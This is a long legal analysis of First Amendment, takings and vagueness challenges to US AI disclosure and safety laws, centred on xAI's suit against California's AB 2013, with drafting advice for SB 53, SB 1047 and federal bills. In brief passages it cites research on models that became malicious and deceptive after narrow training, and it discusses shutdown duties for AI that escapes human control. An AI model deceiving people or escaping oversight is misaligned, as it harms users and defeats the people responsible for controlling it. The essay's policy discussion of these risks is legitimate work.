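California's AB 2013, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the data behind any system they offer to Californians, including free ones. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from or who owns it, roughly how much there is, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, how and why the developer cleaned it, when it was collected, and whether any of it is synthetic (generated rather than collected). The law applies to systems released since January 2022. It exempts systems used only for security or only for flying aircraft, and defence systems used only by federal agencies.

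California's law on disclosing training data has no penalties of its own. A legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through its general unfair competition law, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

xAI sued on December 29, 2025. A day later it posted a short disclosure as a precaution, saying that it gave away no secrets but that California might demand more. OpenAI and Anthropic posted theirs without suing, as Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. The three claims appear in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

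#### Speech

xAI argued that AB 2013 deserves strict scrutiny because it requires a particular message and also takes sides. As evidence of bias, it pointed to the exemptions, which it called a way of favouring some ideas over others, and to a legislative analysis that spoke of helping to "identify and mitigate biases" in AI. By exposing the data, xAI said, California was trying to influence what Grok says. xAI added that the law would fail an easier test too, because consumers care how a model performs and learn nothing from a list of datasets. It already publishes "model cards" with test results for that purpose.

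The argument about exemptions is weak because a company that builds software for aircraft has no particular opinion that the state could be protecting. The argument about motive is stronger, since *Sorrell* shows that a legislature's stated reasons can count against it. But AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose anything about bias, and the most hostile phrase that xAI quoted, about data "riddled" with biases, came from a union federation that supported the bill.

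#### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property. A trade secret is information that its owner takes care to protect and that is valuable because rivals don't have it. xAI said its data sources, their size and its cleaning methods are all trade secrets. Its staff sign confidentiality agreements and can open only the datasets they need.

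xAI put the claim in two ways. The first is that forced publication is a taking in itself, however small the loss, because the owner of a secret owns little more than the right to keep others out. The second relies on a balancing test from 1978, which weighs the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. xAI said it began investing in early 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill, and that the people who gain from publication are its competitors.

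*Monsanto* suggests that the date of each model matters. Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had given the government test data to register its products. The Court found that disclosure could be a taking for data submitted while federal law promised confidentiality, but not for data submitted once companies had legal notice that the government might disclose it. xAI released Grok-1 in November 2023 and Grok-2 in August 2024, and the governor signed AB 2013 that September. Grok-3 and Grok-4 came out in 2025, when xAI knew what California would require. xAI's takings claim is therefore stronger for the two older models, but few buyers now need information about those. xAI can still reply that Monsanto got a valuable registration in return for its data, while selling software to Californians is not a benefit granted by the state.

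Both sides' arguments depend heavily on how detailed the summary must be. Sokhansanj argues that if the attorney general accepts the general statements that OpenAI and Anthropic posted, xAI will have trouble showing that compliance destroys anything. A less detailed summary weakens the takings claim, but it also makes it harder for California to show that the summary helps consumers. xAI has to argue that the same information is useless to buyers and very valuable to rivals. Information can be both, because a rival's engineers can learn something from a source list that means nothing to a person choosing a chatbot.

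#### Vagueness

Under due process, a law must give fair notice of what it requires. AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and its list of 12 topics is only a minimum. xAI said it could not tell whether a high-level summary should be 100 words or 100 pages long.

### The March ruling

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) includes long extracts from his decision.

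Bernal found that the disclosures were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI models. He gave the example of a buyer who, before relying on a model for medical questions, wants to know whether the developer trained it on certain medical data. Some buyers might use the summaries to avoid a model they suspected of political bias, but that was their choice, and nothing in the law suggested a plan to censor models.

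The judge said he might be inclined to call the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, but he still applied *Central Hudson* instead of *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. This is the least convincing part of the ruling, because the Ninth Circuit had already held in *CTIA* that *Zauderer* extends further, and federal trial judges in California have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

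Under Central Hudson, Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to claim that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he saw that xAI could still win if evidence showed that the summaries are of little use in practice, or that California demanded more than it needed. He therefore spoke of a "distinct possibility" of success, though he found that xAI had not shown a likelihood of success.

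The other claims failed mainly for lack of detail. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that Bernal accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets but faulted xAI for pleading its case abstractly. On vagueness, he noted that the law lists what a summary must contain and that xAI had used the word "dataset" easily throughout its own complaint. Both findings could change with better evidence. A company that identified a particular secret and filed it under seal would have a stronger case.

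### The appeal

xAI's opening brief, filed in May, attacks the gap that Bernal left. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), it argues that the only interest California had asserted was "consumer curiosity", which Bernal himself thought was generally not enough, and that he guessed the state might later find a better one. The idea that curiosity is insufficient is best known from a 1996 case in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, blocked Vermont's labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone.

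California replied in July that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also argued that the summaries help people judge where a system's biases and limits might come from. That is a real use, and it gives the state an interest beyond satisfying curiosity. But the argument is slightly risky for the state, because xAI's best evidence of a hidden motive is that the law's supporters talked about bias.

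Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit group, filed a brief for California with 28 scholars and organisations. It deals with xAI's arguments one at a time:

- xAI says commercial speech covers only offers to do business. The group answers that xAI cut a Supreme Court quotation short, and that the full sentence says commercial speech is "usually defined" that way.
- xAI says it has no commercial reason to publish the summaries. The group answers that a tobacco company has no commercial reason to mention cancer either.
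- xAI compares the law to the one in *X Corp.* The group answers that xAI writes its own summary, in its own words, about its own product, and can add whatever explanation it likes.
- xAI says *Stolfi* concerned reports to an agency, while AB 2013 requires publication to everyone. The group answers that Oregon's agency goes on to publish most of what it receives.

The brief compares the summaries to a list of ingredients, and notes that xAI's lawyer made the same comparison at the February hearing when arguing about trade secrets. The comparison helps California on speech but is less helpful on property. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose each brand's ingredients, ruling that the law took their trade secrets.

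The Knight First Amendment Institute, which often opposes the government in speech cases, filed a second brief supporting California. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should review laws less strictly when they spread accurate information about commercial products, because the public cannot judge AI systems while their makers control what anyone knows about them.

The Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI. *X Corp.* raised the same concern, and xAI makes the same complaint about *Stolfi*. California could point out that *Stolfi* covers facts about a particular product that carry no message of their own, so a state could ask what is in Grok's training data but not what xAI thinks of it. AB 2013 makes that answer harder to give because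 the phrase "including, but not limited to" leaves its list of demands open.

The court had published no decision by November 28, Popular AI reports, and Bernal has paused the lower-court case until it does. California has the better chance on this appeal, since xAI must show that it is likely to win and has offered little specific evidence. But a narrow win for California could still hurt other laws. If the court affirms and agrees with Bernal that Central Hudson applies, California and the other western states under the court will have to prove that disclosure laws like this one require no more than necessary. Courts elsewhere would not have to follow the ruling, though they might find it persuasive.

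### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a broad ruling for xAI could endanger three laws on frontier models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could make such laws start and stop unpredictably while models grow more capable.

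A developer can argue that the safety reports these laws require, unlike AB 2013's summaries, are contributions to a public debate and have little to do with a sale. Bernal called the summaries commercial because they help a buyer choose a product. SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most victims of an engineered epidemic would be people who never bought the model.

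The states' best reply is that courts have upheld product labels that protect people other than the buyer. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld a Vermont law that required lamps containing mercury to carry labels explaining how to throw them away safely. The labels were meant to keep mercury out of the environment and did little for the buyer.

How well each duty works will also depend on whether it requires developers to state a fact or make a judgment. Here are the main duties in SB 53, sorted that way.

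| Duty in SB 53 | Fact or judgment | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a new model's release date, languages and intended uses | Fact | Good, probably under Zauderer |
| Publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk | Mixed | Uncertain |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments before release | Mostly judgment | Weakest |
| Report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office | Mostly fact | Good |
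| Report on catastrophic risk from models used inside the company | Judgment, but confidential | Uncertain |

A court could uphold or strike down SB 53's central requirement, that developers publish a framework. A developer can describe its own methods in its own words, which resembles publishing existing terms of service, and *X Corp.* left open the possibility of requiring that. Much of the content is also factual, such as how the company protects unreleased weights. But the framework must cover a category of danger that the legislature defined, so even a developer that thinks the danger is imaginary has to write about it. The courts in *X Corp.* and *NetChoice* both counted similar requirements against the state.

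Risk summaries are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. "The model scored 61% on this test of virology knowledge" is a fact, but "The model does not pose a catastrophic risk" is a prediction on which experts disagree, much as they disagreed about glyphosate. California can fairly distinguish the glyphosate warning, which made sellers express the state's view, from SB 53, which requires only the developer's own conclusion. But the children's risk reports in *NetChoice* also contained each company's own conclusions, and the court still applied strict scrutiny.

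Two California climate laws offer a rough preview of how courts might treat AI disclosure rules. SB 253 makes large companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 makes them describe how climate change threatens their finances. On November 18, 2025, the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 during an appeal but let SB 253 go ahead, according to King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California’s SB 253 and SB 261* (2026). The court therefore blocked the law that requires forecasts and not the one that requires measurements, though its order is temporary and doesn't settle whether either law is valid.

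The amended RAISE Act imposes duties similar to SB 53's but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 usually allows 15 days. A report filed within 72 hours can be just as factual, but the company often won't know the cause yet, so the form should cover what happened and leave the explanation for later.

Challenges to the three laws would also go to different appeals courts. New York's would go to the Second Circuit, which upheld the mercury labels, and Illinois's to the Seventh. In *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), the Seventh Circuit rejected an Illinois rule that shops put a large "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games. The court said that the sticker conveyed a subjective and highly controversial message, unlike a warning that states a fact. That precedent would be an obstacle for any part of SB 315 that makes a developer rate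 the danger of its own model, but not for a clause that requires test scores or an account of a security breach.

### Publishing a report or sending it to a regulator

Confidential reports solve the trade-secret problem more reliably than the speech problem. If a secret goes only to officials who must protect it, its owner can still keep it from competitors. SB 53 partly protects trade secrets by letting developers remove them from what they publish and by keeping them out of the state's public reports. AB 2013 has no such provision.

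The free-speech precedents conflict. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities privately give the attorney general the names of their major donors. *NetChoice* relied on that decision. But in *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit rejected an investment manager's objection to reporting its holdings to the securities regulator, partly because the report went to the agency and not to the public. Requiring donor lists could deter people from joining unpopular causes. Reporting a server breach doesn't carry that risk, so incident reports look closer to the second case.

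The safest way to get facts to the public may be Oregon's method in *Stolfi*, in which the company reports to the state and the state publishes the information. *Riley* supports this method because the Court said the state could publish the fundraisers' financial forms itself. xAI's argument that *Stolfi* doesn't apply because it involved reports to an agency also implies that such reports are easier to defend.

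Outside researchers can't check confidential reports, and a state that defends its law as a service to consumers can't easily explain why consumers may not read them. A legislature that chooses confidentiality should therefore justify that choice by how officials will use the reports, for example to warn hospitals or alert other developers to the same flaw.

### Labels on AI output

The same tests apply to a duty to label AI-generated pictures or tell users they are talking to a machine. "An AI system made this image" is a fact about a product, so a required label on a company's own output has a good chance of being upheld under Zauderer. A required label on someone else's expression is harder to defend. California's AB 2839 required a label on election parodies in type as large as any other text in the video. Christopher Kohls showed that the label would have filled his screen, and Judge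 Mendez found the requirement unduly burdensome when he first blocked most of the law in 2024. A hidden mark that software can read avoids most of this problem because it doesn't change how the picture looks.

### Choosing the wording

Small changes of wording can move a duty from opinion towards fact.

| Riskier | Safer |
|---|---|
| Say whether the training data is biased | List the sources, languages and dates of the training data |
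| Say how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe | List the tests for help with biological weapons, with dates and scores |
| Explain the company's views on extreme risk | Publish the safety policy that the company currently follows |
| Provide a summary "including, but not limited to" these topics | Answer these 12 questions, using the agency's form if you wish |
| Publish everything, whatever its commercial value | Withhold trade secrets, but say what kind of information is missing |

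Under the third row, a developer with no safety policy would have nothing to publish. A separate section of the law can require developers to have one. That section regulates what the developer does, so it may remain in force even if a court strikes down the duty to publish.

The bill's findings should explain who will use each item developers must publish, and for what. A hospital comparing diagnostic tools needs to know which patients' records went into them, and a bank needs to know whether a supplier trained on stolen data. Such examples help answer the objection that the disclosures only satisfy curiosity. For safety information, the findings should cite existing incidents and test results, because *NIFLA* requires a harm that is more than hypothetical. Applying the duty only to models released after the law passes also helps, because it removes the strongest part of a takings claim.

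A developer should be free to add its own comments, including that it thinks the law is foolish. If the legislature wants the public to hear that a model is dangerous, a state agency can study the published scores and say so itself. No company can then object that it was forced to deliver the state's message. *NIFLA* likewise suggested that California run its own advertising campaign about its health services.

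## Writing duties to test, secure and get approval for a model

A law that makes a developer publish its safety policy leaves the developer free to have a poor one. To change how companies behave, a legislature has to require specific actions, such as securing the model's weights, testing the model, keeping safeguards running, withholding a dangerous model or waiting for the government's permission to release it. The free-speech objections generally get stronger in that order, because each duty more directly affects whether the public gets the model.

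California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, combined most of these duties. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to secure the weights, test for dangerous capabilities, keep the ability to shut the model down, and withhold a model that was too dangerous. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so no court reviewed it, but lawyers had already argued about whether it was constitutional.

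### Securing the weights

A developer's objection that weights are speech is weak against a duty to prevent theft but stronger against a limit on publication. Careless drafting can turn the first into the second. For example, a duty to "prevent any third party from obtaining the weights" would also ban open-weight models, even though it doesn't mention them. Adding "without the developer's authorisation" makes the duty cover theft and leaves publication to a separate section.

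### Running tests

A developer could argue that a testing duty compels speech, because it has to make its model produce text and then write down the results. This argument is weak as long as the results stay in the company's files. Governments require water companies and carmakers to test their products, and nobody treats those tests as statements. A duty to publish the results does compel speech, so it belongs in another section of the bill.

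Mark and Scher anticipate a subtler objection, that developers will train their models to pass whatever test the law sets, and that training has side effects nobody fully understands. They cite research in which models trained to write insecure code also became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. A company could therefore claim that a narrow test for weapons knowledge changes what its model says about everything else. This objection is serious only if the law requires the model to pass. If the law only requires testing, a developer can record a bad result and release the model unchanged.

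Who runs the test also matters. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed that developers above a computing threshold submit their models to an Energy Department programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If a government laboratory has to finish its tests before a release, and nothing limits how long it takes, a testing law works as an approval law, because the laboratory's delay can block a release just as a refusal would. The drafter can avoid this by letting the developer go ahead if the laboratory misses a deadline, or by letting accredited private testers do the work.

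### Keeping safeguards and a shutdown ability

Developers have their strongest argument against a safeguard duty when the law specifies what the safeguard must block. A law requiring a filter for questions about pathogens singles out a subject, and a company will say that choosing what its chatbot refuses to discuss is an editorial decision like the ones in *Moody*. A duty to monitor for compromised accounts, limit how fast one customer can send requests, or keep an AI agent out of systems it has no permission to enter is much easier to defend. The same is true of a duty to maintain whatever safeguards the developer chose and tested, because the state then checks whether they still work. The developer may object, though, if the state also decides which safeguards are good enough.

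Shutdown duties are easier to defend because having a switch doesn't affect what a model says. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu's office says the Act would fill a gap, since no law guarantees that the largest developers can switch off a system that malfunctions or escapes human control.

An order to use the switch raises a separate question, because its legality may depend on the reason for it. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court threw out an order that had closed a Minneapolis newspaper for its scandalous attacks on officials. In *Arcara*, it let the authorities close a bookshop because customers were using the premises for prostitution. An order to stop a model because it is breaking into hospital networks resembles the one in *Arcara*, while an order to stop it because of what it tells voters resembles the one in *Near*. A shutdown clause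 should therefore list the events that justify an order and limit them to what the system does, rather than what it says. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California's politicians are now considering emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories.

A developer cannot switch off a copy of an open-weight model on someone else's computer, so a duty to be able to shut down every copy would amount to a ban on releasing such models. SB 1047's final text avoided this by applying the duty only to copies that the developer controlled.

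### Withholding a dangerous model

Under a duty to withhold a model, the company decides whether to release it, and the state can punish a bad decision afterwards. The company doesn't need permission, so the law isn't a prior restraint in the usual sense. It can still be content-based if the danger lies in what the model can explain, which was a problem with SB 1047.

*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, published in Lawfare while the bill was before the legislature, makes the best case that the bill was constitutional. Under the version then being discussed, a developer could certify that it had reasonably excluded the possibility of certain very hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon that could cause mass casualties. Otherwise, the developer had to take precautions against such use. This requirement probably ruled out open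 release, because a developer can't control weights after publishing them, but it applied only to models that the developer couldn't certify as safe.

The argument about weights, which is close to Rozenshtein's, is that a limit on releasing them targets what they do. It holds that outputs aren't anyone's expression either, because developers build these systems to produce statements that neither the company nor the user knows or believes. ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, although OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing about it. A general model is therefore a tool for expression, and Lawfare expects courts to review limits on such tools under intermediate scrutiny. Preventing mass deaths is plainly an important interest, and a law aimed at hazardous capabilities fits that interest well enough.

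On this view, the state could even keep a model off the market indefinitely. If expert testers persuaded the model to design a new bioweapon and the developer couldn't find a way to prevent this, the developer would have to control access to the model or shelve it. Lawfare compares this to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is constitutional even though protesters can't burn effigies until it rains. But California would lose if it rejected certifications without reading them or deliberately set a standard that no model could meet.

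The claim about weights has held up fairly well, at least in the Third Circuit, though Paradis's reply could still be made in other circuits. The claim about outputs looks weaker than it did in 2024. The Supreme Court used the same outdoor-fire example in *Chiles*, but a fire ban applies whatever the protester is burning, while SB 1047 would have applied because of what a model could tell someone. Readers may also have rights in text that has no human speaker.

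As a fallback, Lawfare argues that dangerous capabilities would almost certainly fall into categories that the Court lets governments restrict, such as speech integral to crime or help for foreign terrorists. That is too confident, because neither category fits the release of a general-purpose model well. The state could still have won under strict scrutiny, but only with a much better record.

By the time SB 1047 reached Newsom, legislators had replaced the certification with a duty to take reasonable care and a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the original RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislative leaders agreed to amendments that removed the ban. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as dealing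 with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus around published frameworks, whereas OpenAI once called for the government to license powerful models.

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. A ban on development helps the state's case because it stops engineering work before there is anything to publish. But in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a case about violent video games, the Supreme Court said it makes no difference whether a law restricts creating, distributing or consuming speech. OpenAI could cite that statement if a court accepts that a model's output is speech. The state would answer that it is regulating the safety of a machine, as it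 would if it stopped work on an unsafe printing press.

### When an approval requirement is a prior restraint

An approval law makes it illegal to release a model until an official approves it. If the First Amendment covers what the developer wants to release, the law is an administrative prior restraint. Mark and Scher think such a restraint can survive a First Amendment challenge with four safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

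Each safeguard comes from a case in which an official had too much power. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), an Ohio city let its mayor decide which newspapers could put vending racks on the pavement, with almost no standards for the decision. The Supreme Court struck the scheme down and let the newspaper challenge it without first applying for a permit. An AI developer could rely on this case to attack a vague licensing law on its face, even though *Moody* has made most facial challenges harder. A law that let the agency refuse any model "contrary to the public interest" would be easy to challenge this way, unlike one that let it refuse a model that completes a specified attack on a specified test network.

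The requirement of a prompt decision is harder to reconcile with AI testing. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), a case about customs officers seizing allegedly obscene pictures, the Court allowed the government 14 days to start court proceedings and 60 days from then to get a decision. Those deadlines don't bind an AI agency, and testing a frontier model is more complicated than reviewing a photograph, but an agency that wants nine months to decide should have to explain why.

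Mark and Scher also say that a content-neutral scheme doesn't need these procedural safeguards. That goes slightly too far, because even a neutral scheme needs standards and court review. Relying on neutrality is also risky for an AI bill because, as they accept, safety tests for language models are text-based and a court may well call them content-based. Elsewhere they compare blocking bioweapon instructions to banning conduct, and contrast it with DeepSeek's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. The contrast is a good reason to think that safety rules are less objectionable than political censorship, but they concede that the instructions would still be speech.

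For a content-based scheme, Mark and Scher suggest borrowing risk categories from companies' own policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. This would help show that the law targets the most dangerous capabilities, and a company would struggle to argue that its own category is incomprehensible. The categories should go into the statute or a regulation, though, since a company can rewrite its policy whenever it likes. Mark and Scher add that *Humanitarian Law Project* did not require the government to prove that an attack was imminent. They compare an open-weight release to material support, because the release would give dangerous groups expertise they would otherwise have to find or pay for.

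#### Who has to prove what

The four safeguards conflict with the schemes that inspired the proposal. A drug company must prove to the Food and Drug Administration that its drug is safe and effective, and the drug stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive. Mark and Scher want AI developers to make a similar case for safety, but they also say the law would be constitutional only if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. A bill that simply copied drug law would not meet that condition.

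Merger law offers a compromise. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, though officials can extend the wait by asking for more documents. An agency that wants to stop the deal has to go to court. An AI bill could work the same way: "A developer must submit its test results 30 days before release. The agency may prevent the release only by asking a court for an order within that period, and must prove that the model meets the definition of a dangerous model." The developer would have to produce the evidence, but uncertainty wouldn't automatically keep the model off the market.

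This is less protective than drug law, and 30 days may be too short for an unfamiliar model. The drafter could set a longer wait for an open-weight model than for one that stays on the developer's servers.

Two older disputes over trading software show that the constitutionality of a registration requirement can depend on the product. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit upheld a registration requirement for people who sold a program that generated buy and sell signals for currency futures. The sellers told customers to follow the signals mechanically, so the court didn't treat them as protected speech. In *Taucher v. Born* (1999), a federal trial judge in Washington held that the same kind of requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint on publishers of books, newsletters and software about commodity trading. An AI agent that trades or operates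 machinery resembles the program in *Vartuli*, while a chatbot that explains the options and leaves the choice to its user is closer to the newsletters in *Taucher*.

#### Approval without a statute

The US government has already been approving releases informally. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI said that it began with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 for trusted partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on July 8, 2026 that the Trump administration had approved a broad launch. A company in that position has no statute that sets out the requirements and no deadline it can hold the government to. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court treated a Rhode Island commission's warnings to book distributors as a system of prior restraint, although the commission had no power to ban anything. A developer that could prove similar pressure might win,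 but it would have to sue the government whose cooperation it wants.

Lawmakers have noticed the lack of standards. In a letter about export controls on frontier AI, members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department which "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" it had applied to a decision, according to Rep. Liccardo's office. A licensing statute that specified those standards, criteria, and thresholds would be more restrictive on paper than the informal system, and easier to defend in court.

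### The three bills in Congress

By December 4, 2026, three major bills on frontier AI were under discussion. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and they differ most in how they treat a release that nobody has yet shown to be dangerous.

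| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Rule for an ordinary release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required first | Model must meet government standards |
| Greatest First Amendment risk | Emergency orders | The approval requirement | The standards and orders to block a release |

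*Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act on July 23. Trahan released a revised version in November, which added a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists licensing the private organisations that assess developers among the new office's jobs. Licensing an assessor is legally much safer than licensing a model, because the assessor does regulatory work and the developer can still publish. The prior-restraint problem arises mainly from the Commerce Secretary's power to suspend or restrict training or deployment by emergency order.

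Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, is the clearest example of licensing. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Its chances in court would depend more on its procedures than on the decision to require a licence. It would have a reasonable defence if it set a deadline for decisions, put its criteria in writing and required the government to justify a refusal. If the criteria covered what a model can explain about weapons, the government would also need enough evidence to satisfy strict scrutiny.

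The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before they released them. Internal use is easier to regulate because a company that uses a model for its own research isn't publishing anything. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability rule mostly regulates conduct, at least when the action is something like breaking into a server.

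Its most unusual provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. The center could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs such as chips is probably content-neutral. Whether a limit on capabilities is also content-neutral depends on how officials measure them. Measuring progress at breaking into test networks would be fairly safe, but measuring progress at persuading people would bring back the problem in *Sorrell*.

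In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says that the bill's emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This is close to the "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm that the Supreme Court requires for a classic prior restraint, and following that wording in the statute would help. The Secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. The Secretary might therefore have to judge danger before the safety standards exist, so the emergency clause needs its own definition of danger and a quick court hearing.

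A power to block model releases can become useless if it is written to be easy to defend. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now.

### Compute thresholds

Most frontier AI laws have to define which models they cover, and many do so by the amount of arithmetic used in training. A common estimate for a language model is 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of tokens (words and parts of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

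Suppose a law covers models above 10^26 operations. A developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

A model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations is 4% under a threshold of 10^26, so the law doesn't apply. The developer then uses another 10^25 operations to teach the model to write software. This brings the total to 1.06 × 10^26, so the law now applies if it counts later training, as SB 53 does. A law that counted only the first training run would encourage developers to move work into later stages. The drafter should also say what happens if a different company does the later training, since that company could cross the threshold after doing less than a tenth of the total training.

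The training-compute threshold that triggers the duty is neutral on its face, because an inspector can check the total from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. But the duty itself isn't neutral if it depends on what the model can explain.

The threshold's main fault is that a model's danger doesn't depend only on how much computation went into training it. In the example, adding about 1.7 trillion tokens to the first training run would have crossed the threshold without making the model noticeably more dangerous. If the developer designed the model to use only 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters on each token, the estimate would fall to 9.6 × 10^24, though the model might be nearly as capable. Smaller models can also learn from the answers of larger ones, better methods can produce more capable models with the same computation, and a model can become more capable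 by spending longer on each question after training. A specialised biology model may be dangerous even if it is too small for any frontier law to cover. Newsom warned in his veto message that smaller, specialised models could prove as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 would have covered, or more so.

Intermediate scrutiny allows a rough measure. A compute threshold that only determines who must secure weights or run tests would probably survive, because those duties place a modest burden on the developer of a large but harmless model. A threshold that determined who could publish at all would be much harder to defend, and under strict scrutiny the company would point to the small, dangerous models the law didn't cover. A compute threshold is sensible as a first filter, with test results determining which further requirements apply.

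Any fixed threshold will also go out of date. The FRONTIER Act's new office would be able to review and change the coverage thresholds, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Congress should grant such a power explicitly and specify what evidence justifies a change. Otherwise, a company could claim that officials had changed a threshold just to cover it.

### Vagueness, inspections and agency power

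Developers can challenge a method rule in court without making a free speech claim. The terms "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" in SB 1047's final text would have been open to a vagueness claim. Juries routinely apply such terms, but they can usually compare the defendant's conduct with settled professional practice, and AI developers have much less of it.

The Supreme Court tolerated some vagueness in a business regulation in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). An Illinois village required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, and a shop complained that it couldn't tell which of its pipes and clips the rule covered. The Court rejected the facial challenge, partly because a business can study a commercial regulation and ask officials what it means. It added that a law threatening free speech has to be clearer, so an AI developer will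 try to establish that the rule affects speech before arguing that it is vague. A drafter can reduce the risk by listing precautions that automatically count as reasonable, and by letting a developer get a binding answer from the agency before release.

Permanent government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, raise a Fourth Amendment question about searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they complied. The exception for closely regulated industries is narrow, and the Court named only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. A bill should let a company contest a particular demand quickly, except in an emergency.

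A federal agency also needs clear authority from Congress. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine stops agencies from claiming sweeping new powers under vague old statutes, so Mark and Scher conclude that federal approval of AI models requires new legislation. They consider slow agency procedure one of the biggest obstacles to this. If an agency takes two years to write a testing rule, developers may no longer be building the models it describes.

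### Burdens on interstate commerce

State laws face a further objection because the Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states. Courts infer that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefit justifies. A frontier developer sells one model nationwide and may train it outside California, so it can argue that a California law regulates the whole country.

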